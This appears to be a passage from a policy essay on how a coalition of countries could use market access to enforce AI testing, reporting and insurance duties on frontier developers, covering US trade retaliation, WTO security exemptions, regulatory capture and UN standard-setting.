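*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, a senior official at the UN's telecommunications agency, considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. He thinks the remaining option is national rules that apply to companies worldwide. Emmanuel Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call is a collective version of this approach.

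Suppose the EU and a group of other countries provide 40% of the example developer's $60 billion revenue. At a profit margin of 25%, those markets are worth

0.25 × 0.4 × $60 billion = $6 billion a year.

The developer will comply if testing, audits, incident reports and insurance cost it $500 million a year, but it would rather leave the group's market than stop training larger models if stopping cost it $10 billion a year in profits worldwide. The group can therefore use market access to enforce most of the duties to test, report and insure, even if Washington or Beijing objects, but it cannot use it to enforce a pause. Market access also gives the group little control over a model that a company uses only internally, although the group could punish the company after the model escaped.

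Chinese developers present a different difficulty because several of them publish their models' weights and so have little to lose in Europe. The group would have to regulate the companies that run those models on its territory, for example by forbidding data centres to host a large model that no approved evaluator has tested. It would have to apply the same rule to both Chinese and American models, or European businesses might replace a tested American model with an untested Chinese one.

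The American government could retaliate with tariffs. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That December the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules and named Mistral among the possible targets. Bloomberg expects the planned EU proceedings to add to the tension.

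A single middle-sized country will usually give way to economic pressure, so members of the group would have to promise in advance to respond together. The EU already has a law that allows joint countermeasures against economic coercion, but governments must vote to use it. If American tariffs cost Germany $20 billion while a French developer gained customers, German support might not last. A fund to compensate the countries hit hardest would make the promise more credible.

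Washington could also cut off access to American models. This threat will remain strong until the group has acceptable models of its own, because a European hospital that depends on an American model this year cannot wait for a French replacement. Macron argued in June that nobody would buy American AI if it could disappear at any moment, which gives the United States a reason not to use the threat often.

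**Security exemptions.** World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state take measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. Europe could use this exemption to exclude an untested hacking agent, and the United States could use it to retaliate. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American security defence for tariffs on steel, and the United States refused to accept the rulings. It has also blocked the WTO's appeals body since December 2019 by refusing to let new judges join. A trade court is therefore unlikely to settle such a dispute.

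An AI agreement would need a narrower exemption. If it excluded everything related to national security, a developer with a defence contract could claim that most of its research was exempt. The exemption could instead protect secrets, such as military code, from foreigners, while the duties to contain a system and to warn a country it has harmed would still apply.

**Rules that suit the leaders.** Companies that already dominate a market can often afford to comply with expensive rules, and may even welcome them because smaller rivals are hit harder. A compliance programme that costs $50 million a year takes less than 0.1% of the example developer's revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a rival that brings in $500 million. This is a reason to check who drafts the details of the rules, though it does not make developers' requests for regulation dishonest. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the G7 in June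 that governments should not cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

Those details may end up in technical standards, which attract less attention than treaties. Stokel-Walker reports that the UN's AI for Good Global Commission includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE but nobody from civil society, and that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the UN telecommunications agency's work on testing models. The commission cannot make rules. But if governments allow only models that pass a particular test onto their markets, the test becomes a legal requirement, and whoever writes it decides what models must do to pass.

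Seats for countries without a frontier developer would help, if those countries could afford to use them. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next UN dialogue on AI.
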